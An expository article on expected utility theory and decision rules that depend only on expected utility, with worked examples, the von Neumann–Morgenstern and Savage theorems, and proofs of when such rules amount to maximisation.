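# Expected utility maximisation and other decision rules that depend only on expected utility

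## Lotteries, preferences and expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account in decision theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number that reflects how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by how likely the option makes each outcome. The theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, and an agent that follows it is indifferent between two options whose expected utilities are equal.

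It is less clear whether, conversely, an agent that treats options of equal expected utility alike must be maximising expected utility. An agent that always sought the *lowest* expected utility would also treat such options alike, as would an agent following any other EU-determined rule, meaning a rule that depends on the options only through their expected utilities. Some of these agents may still count as maximisers, perhaps of a different utility function. Whether they do depends on what it takes to be a maximiser, and the usual answer rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

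### Four options

An outcome is one of the ways things may turn out, described as finely as the decision problem requires. A lottery is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and a sure outcome is the special case with probability 1. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility (EU) of a lottery X is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

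EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Take three outcomes, worst, middle and best, with utilities 0, 4 and 10, and four options built from them.

| Option | Chance of worst | Chance of middle | Chance of best | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 | 4 |
| B | 60% | 0 | 40% | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| C | 30% | 0 | 70% | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| D | 80% | 0 | 20% | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

An expected utility maximiser ranks C first and D last, and is indifferent between A and B, even though A guarantees the middle outcome and B never yields it.

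Lotteries can also have lotteries as prizes. The mixture pX + (1−p)Y yields lottery X with probability p and lottery Y with probability 1−p. An even mixture of C and D, for instance, gives the best outcome with probability ½ × 70% + ½ × 20% = 45%, and the theory treats it as the same option as a single draw at those odds. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as an axiom of its own, the reduction of compound lotteries. Defining a lottery as a bare assignment of probabilities builds it in from the start. The mixture's expected utility is 4.5, halfway between 7 and 2, and the pattern is general:

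EU(pX + (1−p)Y) = p × EU(X) + (1−p) × EU(Y)

Most of what follows about expected utility comes out of this equation.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The choice of 0, 4 and 10 as utilities needs explaining. Early in the twentieth century the ordinalists, including Vilfredo Pareto, argued that people's choices reveal only the order in which they rank things, so any numbers that preserve the order are equally good. If they were right, comparisons of expected utility would be worthless, because the result could depend on which numbers were used. For example, if the utility of the middle outcome were raised from 4 to 8, the three outcomes would keep their order, but A would now have an expected utility of 8 and beat C.

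Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, answered by looking at preferences over lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and B, that is, between getting the middle outcome for sure and having a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. Then the utility of the middle outcome is 40% of the way from that of the worst to that of the best, which is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

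That method assumes that the agent weighs lotteries by their expected utility in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with conditions on the agent's preferences alone. Write X ≽ Y when the agent finds X at least as good as Y, X ~ Y when it finds each at least as good as the other, and X ≻ Y when it strictly prefers X. The conditions, for all lotteries X, Y and Z, are these:

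- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then there is a probability p, from 0 to 1 inclusive, for which pX + (1−p)Z ~ Y.
- Independence: for every p above 0 and up to 1, X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.

Completeness and transitivity together make the agent's preferences a preference ordering, a ranking of all the options with ties allowed. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Many people think they would never risk death to gain $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death.

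Independence is the most contested of the four. It requires that when two lotteries share a part, the shared part makes no difference to which is better. In 1953 Maurice Allais found a case where many people's preferences violate this. In one version there are a hundred tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. In the second choice, the 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options pay nothing under both, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people prefer the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

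The words "exactly when" in the independence axiom also matter, because a one-way condition is too weak to guarantee an expected utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give only one direction, that if X ≽ Y then the mixture with X is at least as good as the mixture with Y. Suppose an agent faces only lotteries between worst and best, regards every lottery with some chance of the best as equally good, and ranks the sure worst outcome below them. Its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they satisfy the one-way condition. But no expected utility function fits them, because expected utility would rise steadily with the chance of the best outcome. The two-way axiom excludes this agent because it is indifferent between the sure best outcome and an even mixture of best and worst, so independence would require it to be indifferent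 between best and worst as well.

With the two-way axiom in place, the theorem for a finite set of outcomes is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a proof of both directions that a computer has checked line by line.

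The proof constructs the utility function from the axioms. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. For every other outcome o, continuity guarantees a probability q at which the agent is indifferent between o and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. This q is u(o). Each outcome in any lottery can then be replaced with its matching best-or-worst lottery, and independence guarantees that no replacement changes the lottery's place in the agent's ranking. After all the replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain as possible prizes, and the probability of the best is Σ p(o) × u(o), the expected utility of the original lottery. Independence also ensures that the agent prefers a higher probability of the best outcome, so ranking lotteries by expected utility matches the agent's own ranking. For example, an even chance of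 the middle or best outcome becomes a lottery with a 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 probability of the best, so it is exactly as good as C.

In the other direction, completeness and transitivity hold because numbers are themselves in order. Independence follows from the equation for mixtures, since

EU(pX + (1−p)Z) − EU(pY + (1−p)Z) = p × (EU(X) − EU(Y)),

and with p above 0 the two sides are positive, zero or negative together. For continuity it is enough to solve for p. Option A (EU 4) lies between C (EU 7) and D (EU 2), so p = (4 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 0.4, and the mixture 0.4C + 0.6D turns out to be option B.

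### How far preferences fix the numbers

The preferences do not determine a unique utility function. A positive affine transformation, which replaces u with au + b where a is greater than 0, changes every expected utility from EU to a × EU + b, so every comparison stays the same. Doubling the utilities in the example and adding 5 gives utilities of 5, 13 and 25 for the three outcomes, and expected utilities of 13 for A, 13 for B, 19 for C and 9 for D.

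After any other change to the utility function, its expectation would no longer represent the agent's preferences. Because the agent is indifferent between A and B, any function whose expectation represents those preferences must put the middle outcome 40% of the way from worst to best. Choosing utilities for the worst and best outcomes therefore fixes the utility of the middle one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility in this respect to temperature. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second temperature is "twice" the first only in Celsius. Likewise, the best outcome has two and a half times the utility of the middle one on the original scale but not on the new one. Ratios of differences stay the same, so the step from middle to best is one and a half times the step from worst to middle on both scales.

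The requirement that a be positive matters for the question about equal treatment. Multiplying the utilities by −1 gives A and B −4 each, C −7 and D −2, which reverses the ranking and puts D first. All ties remain, including the one between A and B, so ties alone cannot show that an agent is a maximiser.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given. Economists call this risk, and they call it uncertainty when no probabilities are given. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate risk with roulette and uncertainty with a horse race. Most decisions resemble the horse race. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she has to judge for herself how far they apply to the day of the climb.

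Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) covers such cases. His options are acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for instance, yields a comfortable walk if it stays dry and a wet one if it rains. Savage assumed that an agent has a preference ordering over all such acts, including ones that nobody could carry out, like an act that yields the same wet walk whether or not it rains. He proved that if the ordering satisfies his postulates, there are a probability function P over the states and a utility function u such that the agent prefers acts with higher values of Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. P is unique, and u is unique up to positive affine transformation.

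The probabilities come from preferences between bets. An agent that would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely, and one of Savage's postulates requires that this preference stay the same when the prize changes. Another, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of independence. It says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act is better. Comparing acts can also give numerical probabilities. Ramsey's method replaces the stated odds with states, so option B might become an act that yields the best outcome if it rains tomorrow and the worst otherwise. If an agent with utilities 0, 4 and 10 weighs acts by their expected utility and is indifferent between this act and A, its probability of rain must be (4 − 0)/(10 − 0), or 0.4.

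An agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's postulates maximises expected utility, but an agent can maximise expected utility without satisfying all of them. One postulate requires that the agent can divide the states finely enough that changing the outcome in any one part would not reverse a strict preference. An agent that maximises expected utility over only a few states violates this postulate without any error in reasoning. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states that some of Savage's conditions are not requirements of rationality. There is also a dispute about whether the probabilities derived from an agent's preferences are its real beliefs.

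### An ordering, a number, a rule and a procedure

The phrase "expected utility maximiser" can describe four different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The agent's preference ordering is only its ranking of all the lotteries, which in the example includes C ≻ A ~ B ≻ D. Observed choices are imperfect evidence of this ranking. If an agent picks A when offered A or B, it may prefer A, or it may be indifferent and have picked at random. Saying that an agent treats A and B alike means that it ranks them equally, and one choice cannot establish this.

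Numbers assigned to options represent the ordering if better options get higher numbers. The maximiser's expected utilities do this, with 7 for C, 4 for both A and B, and 2 for D. Their squares, 49, 16 and 4, represent the same ordering equally well, but they are not expectations of anything. For example, an even mixture of C and the sure worst outcome has an expected utility of 3.5, whose square is 12.25, while the average of the squares 49 and 0 is 24.5. So the ordering alone does not determine that the number attached to each option is its expected utility. When decision theorists say that an agent "can be represented as" maximising expected utility, they mean that the expectations of *some* utility function rank the options as the agent does.

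A decision rule takes an agent's tastes and beliefs and returns a ranking of the options or a choice among them. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, stress that representing a rule is harder than representing a preference ordering, because two rules are the same only if they agree for every set of tastes and beliefs. One of their examples is maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome. For an agent that values all three outcomes equally, maximin and expected utility maximisation both return a tie among all the options. With utilities of 0, 4 and 10 they disagree, since maximin puts A first and ties the other three options at 0.

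Finally, an agent has a decision procedure, which is whatever goes on inside it when it decides. It might calculate expected utilities, follow a habit that gives the same answers, or look the answer up in a table. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are about orderings and assume nothing about procedure. Economists usually say that agents act *as if* they computed an expected utility, a phrase that Mongin and Pivato apply to Savage's theory. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts that behaviouristic reading, on which utilities merely represent preferences, with a mentalistic one, on which they are psychologically real. On the behaviouristic reading, an agent that uses a table containing no utilities can still be an expected utility maximiser.

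## Rules that look only at expected utility

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) formally defined EU-determined rules while extending a theorem about power-seeking from maximisers to other agents.

### The definition

Suppose there are d possible outcomes. A lottery x is then a list of d probabilities, and a utility function u is a list of d numbers. The lottery's expected utility is xᵀu, the sum of each probability times the corresponding utility. For option B from the earlier example, x is (0.6, 0, 0.4) and u is (0, 4, 10), so xᵀu is 4, as before.

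The definition concerns a function f that takes one or more sets of lotteries, X₁ to Xₘ, together with a utility function, and returns a number. In most applications there are two sets: the menu M, which contains every option open to the agent, and some part S of that menu. The number f(S, M | u) is then the probability that an agent with utility function u chooses something in S. The function f is EU-determined if there is a family of functions g such that, for all the sets and utility functions in question,

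f(X₁, …, Xₘ | u) = g^{|X₁|, …, |Xₘ|}([x₁ᵀu], …, [xₘᵀu])

The square brackets stand for multisets, collections in which order does not matter but repetitions count. So [x₁ᵀu] is the multiset of the expected utilities of all the lotteries in X₁. The superscript |X₁| is the number of lotteries in X₁, and it shows which member of the family g applies. The examples below omit the superscript because the size is also clear from the multiset.

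When the menu consists of A, B, C and D, its multiset of expected utilities is [7, 4, 4, 2]. The probability of choosing A is g([4], [7, 4, 4, 2]), and so is the probability of choosing B. A is a sure thing and B is a gamble, but this difference cannot affect the choice because g depends only on expected utilities.

The definition puts no other restriction on g, so the probability of choosing an option need not rise with its expected utility, and the output need not even be a probability. For example, one of Turner and Tadepalli's functions returns 1 if the best option in S is at least as good as everything on the menu, and 0 otherwise. On a menu of A, B and D, it returns 1 for both A and B.

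### Six rules and four options

Here is how often an agent following each of six EU-determined rules would choose each option, if it splits ties evenly.

| Rule | A (EU 4) | B (EU 4) | C (EU 7) | D (EU 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Minimise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Choose uniformly at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Aim for the EU nearest 5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Accept any EU of at least 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
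| Take the best of two random draws | 25% | 25% | 44% | 6% |

Uniform random choice counts as a rule that depends only on expected utility. It ignores everything about the lotteries, including their expected utilities, so it doesn't depend on anything else about them. Its g is the number of options in S divided by the number on the menu.

The agent that aims for 5 chooses A or B because their expected utility of 4 is the closest available. If it could also choose at random between options, it could achieve exactly 5, for instance by taking C with 60% probability and D with 40%, since 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5. AI researchers have built systems with this kind of goal. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, cite decision transformers, whose goal is to make the expected return equal a particular value.

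The agent that accepts any expected utility of at least 3 picks at random among the options that qualify. With a threshold of 8, no option would qualify, and Turner and Tadepalli's formula would give every option a probability of 0, so a real agent would need a fallback.

Under the last rule, the agent draws an option at random k times, putting it back each time, and takes the best option it drew. With two draws there are 16 equally likely pairs. The agent chooses C in the 7 pairs that include it and D only in the pair where it draws D twice, and A and B share the other 8. With one draw the rule is uniform random choice, and with ten draws the agent chooses C about 94% of the time.

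### Indifference, equal odds and interchangeability

"Treating A and B alike" can mean that the agent is indifferent between them, that it is equally likely to choose either, or that swapping one for the other on a menu does not change its verdict on the remaining options.

If a preference ordering is the same whatever options are available, it depends only on expected utility exactly when the agent is indifferent between any two options with equal expected utility. To see why, let A and B be two such options. If the ordering depends only on expected utility, A compares with B exactly as B compares with A, so by completeness the agent finds each at least as good as the other. Conversely, if the agent is always indifferent between such options, transitivity ensures that A and B compare in the same way with every third option, so only expected utility can matter. The three meanings are no longer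 equivalent when an agent has to choose.

#### Breaking ties

A maximiser that breaks ties alphabetically always takes A from a menu of A, B and D, even though it is indifferent between A and B. Its ranking of the options is EU-determined, but its choices are not, because g([4], [4, 4, 2]) would have to equal both 1, the probability of choosing A, and 0, the probability of choosing B.

This agent can also fail the swapping test, but only when at least three options tie. Let E be an even mixture of A and B, which also has an expected utility of 4. The agent chooses B from a menu of B and E. If A replaces E, the agent chooses A, so B's chance of being chosen falls from 100% to 0% even though A and E have the same expected utility.

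How an agent breaks ties is separate from what it prefers. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) made this precise for random choices that satisfy Luce's choice axiom, a condition on how choice probabilities must relate across menus. They proved that such an agent always picks from the options that are best by some preference ordering, and that its probability of picking each of those options follows a tie-breaking rule that satisfies its own consistency condition.

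In their theorem, the best options are those the agent chooses with positive probability. The alphabetical maximiser never chooses B when A is available, so an observer who applied the theorem to its choices would conclude that it strictly prefers A. A better test is to improve B slightly. If B's chance of the best outcome rises from 40% to 41%, its expected utility becomes 4.1 and the agent switches to it. It would violate continuity for the agent to strictly prefer A but let any gain in expected utility, however small, override that preference. A mixture of A and D would then be worse than B whenever the probability of A was below 1, and better than B when it was exactly 1, so no mixture would be just as good as B.

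An agent that chooses C and D with equal probability is not necessarily indifferent between them either. It may prefer C but choose at random because, for example, it promised to draw lots. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), choosing uniformly at random should count as rational when an agent is indifferent between the options. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow an indifferent agent to choose this way but do not require it, since they concern only how the agent ranks lotteries.

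#### Adding a duplicate

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, call two options duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the remaining options' chances of being chosen. Under an EU-determined rule, any two options with equal expected utility are duplicates. For example, the menus {A, C, D} and {B, C, D} both have the multiset of expected utilities [7, 4, 2], so C has the same chance of being chosen from each.

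Adding a duplicate to a menu, unlike swapping one in, can change how often the other options are chosen. A uniform random chooser with a menu of A and C takes C half the time. If B joins the menu, the chance of C drops to a third, although B has the same expected utility as A. The chance drops by the same amount for an agent that accepts anything worth at least 3, and for an agent that takes the best of two draws it falls from 3/4 to 5/9. A maximiser takes C every time on both menus.

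These differences are possible because the definition uses multisets. If g took a plain set of expected utilities, {4, 7} would describe both menus, and the chance of C could not change. The menu itself, however, is a set of lotteries, so two actions that lead to the same lottery count as one option. A and B count as two options because their probabilities differ.

In 1960, Gérard Debreu raised the question of whether an agent in the theory of random choice should count duplicates separately. Gul and colleagues illustrate his point with a traveller who chooses between a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. The traveller is equally likely to take either of any two options, but when all three are available, takes the train more often than either bus. In another version, there are three buses that differ only in colour. Offered the train and one bus, the traveller takes the bus 60% of the time.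 Offered the train and all three buses, the traveller takes each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. Under a rule that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, each option has a fixed weight and is chosen with a probability proportional to it. The weights here would be 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, so adding the other two buses would lower the train's chance from 40% to 2/11, or about 18%. To avoid this, Gul and colleagues add an assumption that duplicates count as a single option.

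The traveller with two buses also shows a limit of EU-determined rules. Suppose the two buses and the train all have the same expected utility r. Then each is chosen with the same chance, g([r], [r, r, r]), which has to be one third. The traveller's chances differ from this because the buses resemble each other more than they resemble the train, and expected utilities don't reflect resemblance.

#### Uneven defaults

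Some rules start from a default distribution over the options and adjust it in favour of higher utility. A quantiliser, for example, sorts the options by utility and samples from the top fraction q of the default distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) takes the default from human demonstrations, so that an AI system will stay close to what people do. Suppose people choose A 40% of the time, B 10%, C 10% and D 40%, and the agent's utility function ranks A and B equally and D lowest. If q is 60%, the top fraction contains all the probability on A, B and C. Dividing by 0.6 gives A a chance of 67% and B and C 17% each. The agent therefore chooses A four times as often as B, although they have the same utility, because people do.

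With a uniform default, A and B have the same chance of being chosen if the agent also splits ties evenly. At q = 50%, C takes up half of the top group, leaving room for only one of A and B. Carey allows such ties to be ordered arbitrarily. If A is ranked above B, A has a 50% chance of being chosen and B has none, which again puts the rule outside the class.

A secondary criterion can have the same effect. Dima and colleagues design agents that must keep the expected totals of certain measured quantities within an acceptable range, and that act cautiously within that constraint. If utility is the only quantity and the range is 3 to 5, both A and B are acceptable, and a criterion that favoured certainty would pick A. The final choice is then not EU-determined, even though the test of acceptability is.

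### Rules outside the class

The rules in the last few paragraphs stay close to expected utility and fail only in how they pick among equals. Others fail at the level of ranking or ignore utility in the wrong way:

- Maximin ranks each option by its worst possible outcome.
- Mean minus variance ranks each option by its expected utility minus the variance of its utility.
- A fixed-action rule takes the same action whatever its consequences.

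Maximin ranks option A above option B, although both have an expected utility of 4. A rule that depends only on expected utility could not rank one above the other, so maximin is not such a rule.

Subtracting the variance also separates A and B. A has no variance and keeps its score of 4. B has a variance of 0.6 × 4² + 0.4 × 6² = 24, so its score is −20. C and D have the same possible prizes, and C offers a much better chance of the best one, yet both score −14. The variance penalty cancels C's whole advantage.

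It is less obvious that the fixed-action rule is outside the class, because uniform random choice also ignores utility and is in the class. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the rule with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a stubborn player always moves down. In a simpler game, moving left leads for certain to an outcome with utility 10, and moving right to one with utility 5. An agent that always moves left is certain to choose the option worth 10, so the probability of that choice, g([10], [10, 5]), is 1. If the two utilities are exchanged, the agent still moves left, which is now worth 5, so g([10], [10, 5]) = 0. The same expression cannot have both values, so the rule is not in the class. A uniform random chooser picks the option worth 10 half the time before and after the exchange, so no contradiction arises.

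### Under which utility function?

The last argument depended on changing the utility function. With the first set of utilities alone, the agent that always moves left would have looked exactly like a maximiser. A decision rule in Chu and Halpern's sense takes tastes as an input, so one can vary them and see how the resulting choices change. A particular agent's preferences are given, so one can only ask whether they are EU-determined under a specified utility function.

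Whether preferences are EU-determined can depend on the utility function. Suppose an investor maximises the expected square root of her winnings in dollars. She prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because √50 is about 7.1 and the gamble's expected square root is 5. If utility is the square root of her winnings, she is an expected utility maximiser, so her preferences are EU-determined. But they are not EU-determined if utility is the number of dollars, because both options then have an expected utility of 50 and she still prefers one of them.

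Other preferences are not EU-determined under any utility function. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries over the worst, middle and best outcomes by maximin. Whatever utilities one assigns to those outcomes, either two are equal or one lies strictly between the other two. If two are equal, those two sure outcomes have the same expected utility. Otherwise, the sure outcome with the intermediate utility has the same expected utility as some gamble on the other two. In either case, the agent is not indifferent between the two options, because their worst possible outcomes differ. An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries, however, has EU-determined preferences under every utility function.

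Preferences that are EU-determined remain so when the utilities are rescaled, but the numbers in the rule may have to change. If the utilities are doubled and increased by 5, as before, an agent that still aimed for 5 would now choose D, whose expected utility is 9, and one that still accepted anything of at least 3 would accept all four options. To make their original choices, they would need a target of 15 and a threshold of 11. Any positive affine transformation can be handled in the same way, by applying it to the target and the threshold. Reversing the sign of the utilities also keeps every tie, so an agent that minimises the expected value of u has EU-determined preferences under both u and −u.

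Economists who study repeated or random choices often assume Simple Scalability. As Si (2026) explains in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, this means that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their positions on a single utility scale, and that choices are more consistent when the gap is larger. In one experiment on snacks, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over Fruit Snacks and 61% favoured KitKat over Fruit Snacks. If KitKat is above M&M's on the scale and M&M's are above Fruit Snacks, the gap between KitKat and Fruit Snacks is the largest, so the last figure should be higher than 84%.

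Si shows that a mixed population could produce these figures without any randomness. In the example, 58% of people rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, and another 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last. The remaining 39% rank Fruit Snacks first, including 23% of the population who prefer KitKat to M&M's and 16% who prefer M&M's to KitKat. Each person always chooses the snack with the highest utility on their own scale, but no single scale of the kind Simple Scalability requires fits the population's combined choices.

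## When a ranking based on expected utility is maximisation

Some EU-determined preferences are those of an expected utility maximiser, possibly with a different utility function, and others are not. To tell them apart, consider an agent with a single preference ordering over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, where the ordering is EU-determined under a utility function u. Let m and M be the lowest and highest utilities of the outcomes, with m < M. Every number from m to M is the expected utility of some lottery, so the agent's preferences amount to a ranking of these numbers, which run from 0 to 10 in the running example.

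Some EU-determined rules don't give an agent a single ordering of options. Suppose C has higher expected utility than A. An agent that always takes the option with the second-highest expected utility picks A from a menu of A and C, but picks C if the menu also includes an option that guarantees the best outcome. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, recall a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. The results below concern agents whose ranking of two options stays the same whatever else is on the menu.

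### Transforming expected utility

A score can usually describe the ranking. The agent calculates an option's expected utility, applies some function g to it, and prefers options with a higher g(EU). The table below lists seven such scores. Its last column gives a utility function whose expectation ranks all lotteries as the score does, if there is one.

| Score g(EU) | Ranking of the four options | Matching utility function |
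|---|---|---|
| EU squared | C ≻ A ~ B ≻ D | u |
| EU, plus 100 if EU is at least 5 | C ≻ A ~ B ≻ D | u |
| Minus EU | D ≻ A ~ B ≻ C | −u |
| Always 0 | A ~ B ~ C ~ D | any constant |
| Minus the distance of EU from 5 | A ~ B ≻ C ≻ D | none |
| 1 if EU is at least 3, otherwise 0 | A ~ B ~ C ≻ D | none |
| EU or 6, whichever is lower | C ≻ A ~ B ≻ D | none |

Applying a strictly increasing function g to expected utility changes the scores but not the ranking. This is true even if g jumps, as it does for the agent that adds a bonus of 100 at an expected utility of 5. Conversely, *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin) points out that if an agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every score that represents them is either the expectation of a utility function or an increasing transformation of such an expectation.

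A strictly decreasing g reverses every comparison, so the agent maximises the expected value of −u. A constant g makes the agent indifferent between all lotteries, so the agent trivially maximises the expected value of a utility function that gives every outcome the same number.

For any other g, no utility function's expected value ranks all lotteries the same way. The capped score in the last row is not maximisation, although it ranks A, B, C and D exactly as u does. It ties C with the sure best outcome, because both score 6, and no utility function gives both that tie and the rest of the ranking.

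A few EU-determined orderings have no score. Suppose an agent prefers expected utilities closer to 5 and, of two at the same distance, prefers the lower. It ranks 4 immediately above 6, and 3 immediately above 7. A score g would therefore have a gap between g(6) and g(4), another between g(7) and g(3), and so on for every distance up to 5. These gaps could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that lay in no other gap. But there are more distances than fractions, so no such score exists. The proofs below use only the ranking, so they cover this agent too.

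### Rankings that satisfy independence

If an EU-determined preference ordering satisfies independence, the agent maximises expected utility, minimises it, or is indifferent between all lotteries.

To prove this, take any two levels of expected utility a and b, with a greater than b, and let p = (a − b)/(M − m). If p is 1, the two levels are M and m themselves. Otherwise, let c = (a − pM)/(1 − p). Then

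a = pM + (1−p)c

b = pm + (1−p)c

The first equation restates the definition of c, and the second follows from it because a − b = p(M − m). The number c also lies between m and M, because it could exceed M only if a did and fall below m only if b did. So some lottery Z has expected utility c.

Mixing Z with the best outcome, where the best outcome has probability p, gives a lottery with expected utility a. Mixing Z with the worst outcome in the same proportions gives one with expected utility b. By independence, the agent ranks the first mixture against the second as it ranks the best outcome against the worst. Since its ranking depends only on expected utility, it ranks every lottery with expected utility a against every lottery with expected utility b in the same way.

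The agent's preference between the best and worst outcomes therefore determines all its other preferences. If it prefers the best outcome, it always prefers higher expected utility. If it prefers the worst, it always prefers lower expected utility, and if it is indifferent between the two, it is indifferent among all options.

Options C and D illustrate the proof. Their expected utilities are 7 and 2, so p = (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5 and c = (7 − 5)/0.5 = 4, which is the expected utility of A. An even mixture of the best outcome and A has an expected utility of 7, the same as C, and an even mixture of the worst outcome and A has an expected utility of 2, the same as D. The agent must therefore rank C and D in the same order as the best and worst outcomes.

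An agent that maximises the expectation of any utility function, not necessarily u, satisfies independence. So if its ranking also has the form g(EU), g must be strictly increasing, strictly decreasing or constant.

#### What the proof assumes

Both directions of the independence axiom are necessary. The agent described earlier ranks getting the worst outcome for certain last and is indifferent among all other options. Its preferences depend only on expected utility and satisfy the one-way condition, but none of the three descriptions fits it.

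The proof does not use transitivity, which follows from the result. Without completeness, there would be one more possibility, an agent that cannot compare the best outcome with the worst and so cannot compare any two lotteries with different expected utilities.

The proof also does not use continuity, although preferences can satisfy independence without being continuous. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, describe a person who values money but finds fame infinitely more valuable, so that money matters only when fame is equal. Her preferences satisfy independence but violate continuity. They cannot be EU-determined, because she would then maximise or minimise the expectation of a utility function, and her preferences would be continuous. Requiring preferences to depend on a single real number for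 each lottery makes a separate continuity axiom unnecessary.

#### Harsanyi's theorem for one person

The result is closely related to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a social observer's utility function must be a weighted sum of the utilities of a group's members, plus a constant. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, found Harsanyi's proof faulty and gave a short replacement, whose main premise is that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. In a group of one, the observer is therefore indifferent between options with the same expected utility for that person, so the observer's preferences are EU-determined.

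In that case Coulhon and Mongin's proof is only a few lines long. Let w be the expected utility of an option for the observer. Because it depends only on the option's expected utility for the one member, w = F(EU) for some function F. Both quantities average out over mixtures, so

F(pa + (1−p)b) = pF(a) + (1−p)F(b)

for all levels a and b. The graph of F is therefore a straight line, and the observer's utility function is ku + t for some numbers k and t. A positive k makes the observer a maximiser of u, a negative k makes it a minimiser, and k = 0 makes it indifferent to everything.

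This proof assumes that the observer has an expected utility function, and hence that its preferences are continuous. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, showed that without this assumption, options with equal weighted sums need not tie in larger groups. The observer might, for example, follow one member's utility and use another's only to break ties, which is impossible in a group of one because there is no second member.

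Mongin also proved that, for a ranking of utility levels, independence is equivalent to invariance under positive affine transformations. With one person, this means that a and b are ranked the same way as ka + t and kb + t, for any positive k and any t. If every real number were an available level, one could compare any a with a smaller b by subtracting b from both and dividing by a − b, which would reduce the comparison to one of 1 with 0. But the expected utilities of actual lotteries lie between m and M, and this rescaling might give a level outside that range. The proof by mixtures avoids this problem by shrinking the gap between M and m to the size of the gap between a and b.

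Indifference between options with equal expected utility does not determine the sign of k. In the theorem for groups, a member's weight can also be negative, which d'Aspremont and Mongin list among the objections to using the theorem in ethics. The usual remedy is to assume that the observer prefers an option whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. For a single agent that satisfies independence, a much weaker assumption is enough, namely that the agent prefers the best outcome to the worst.

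### Rankings that favour a better chance of the best outcome

Expected utility maximisation also follows without independence if the agent's preferences are EU-determined and, of any two lotteries between the best and worst outcomes, it prefers the one with the higher chance of the best.

The proof uses the fact that these simple lotteries cover every level of expected utility. A lottery that yields the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise has an expected utility of m + q(M − m), which goes from m to M as q goes from 0 to 1. Any lottery therefore has a match, a best-or-worst lottery with the same expected utility. If X has a higher expected utility than Y, the match for X has a higher chance of the best outcome than the match for Y, so the agent prefers it. Since only expected utility matters, the agent also prefers X to Y. In the running example, B is the match for A,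 while C and D are already best-or-worst lotteries.

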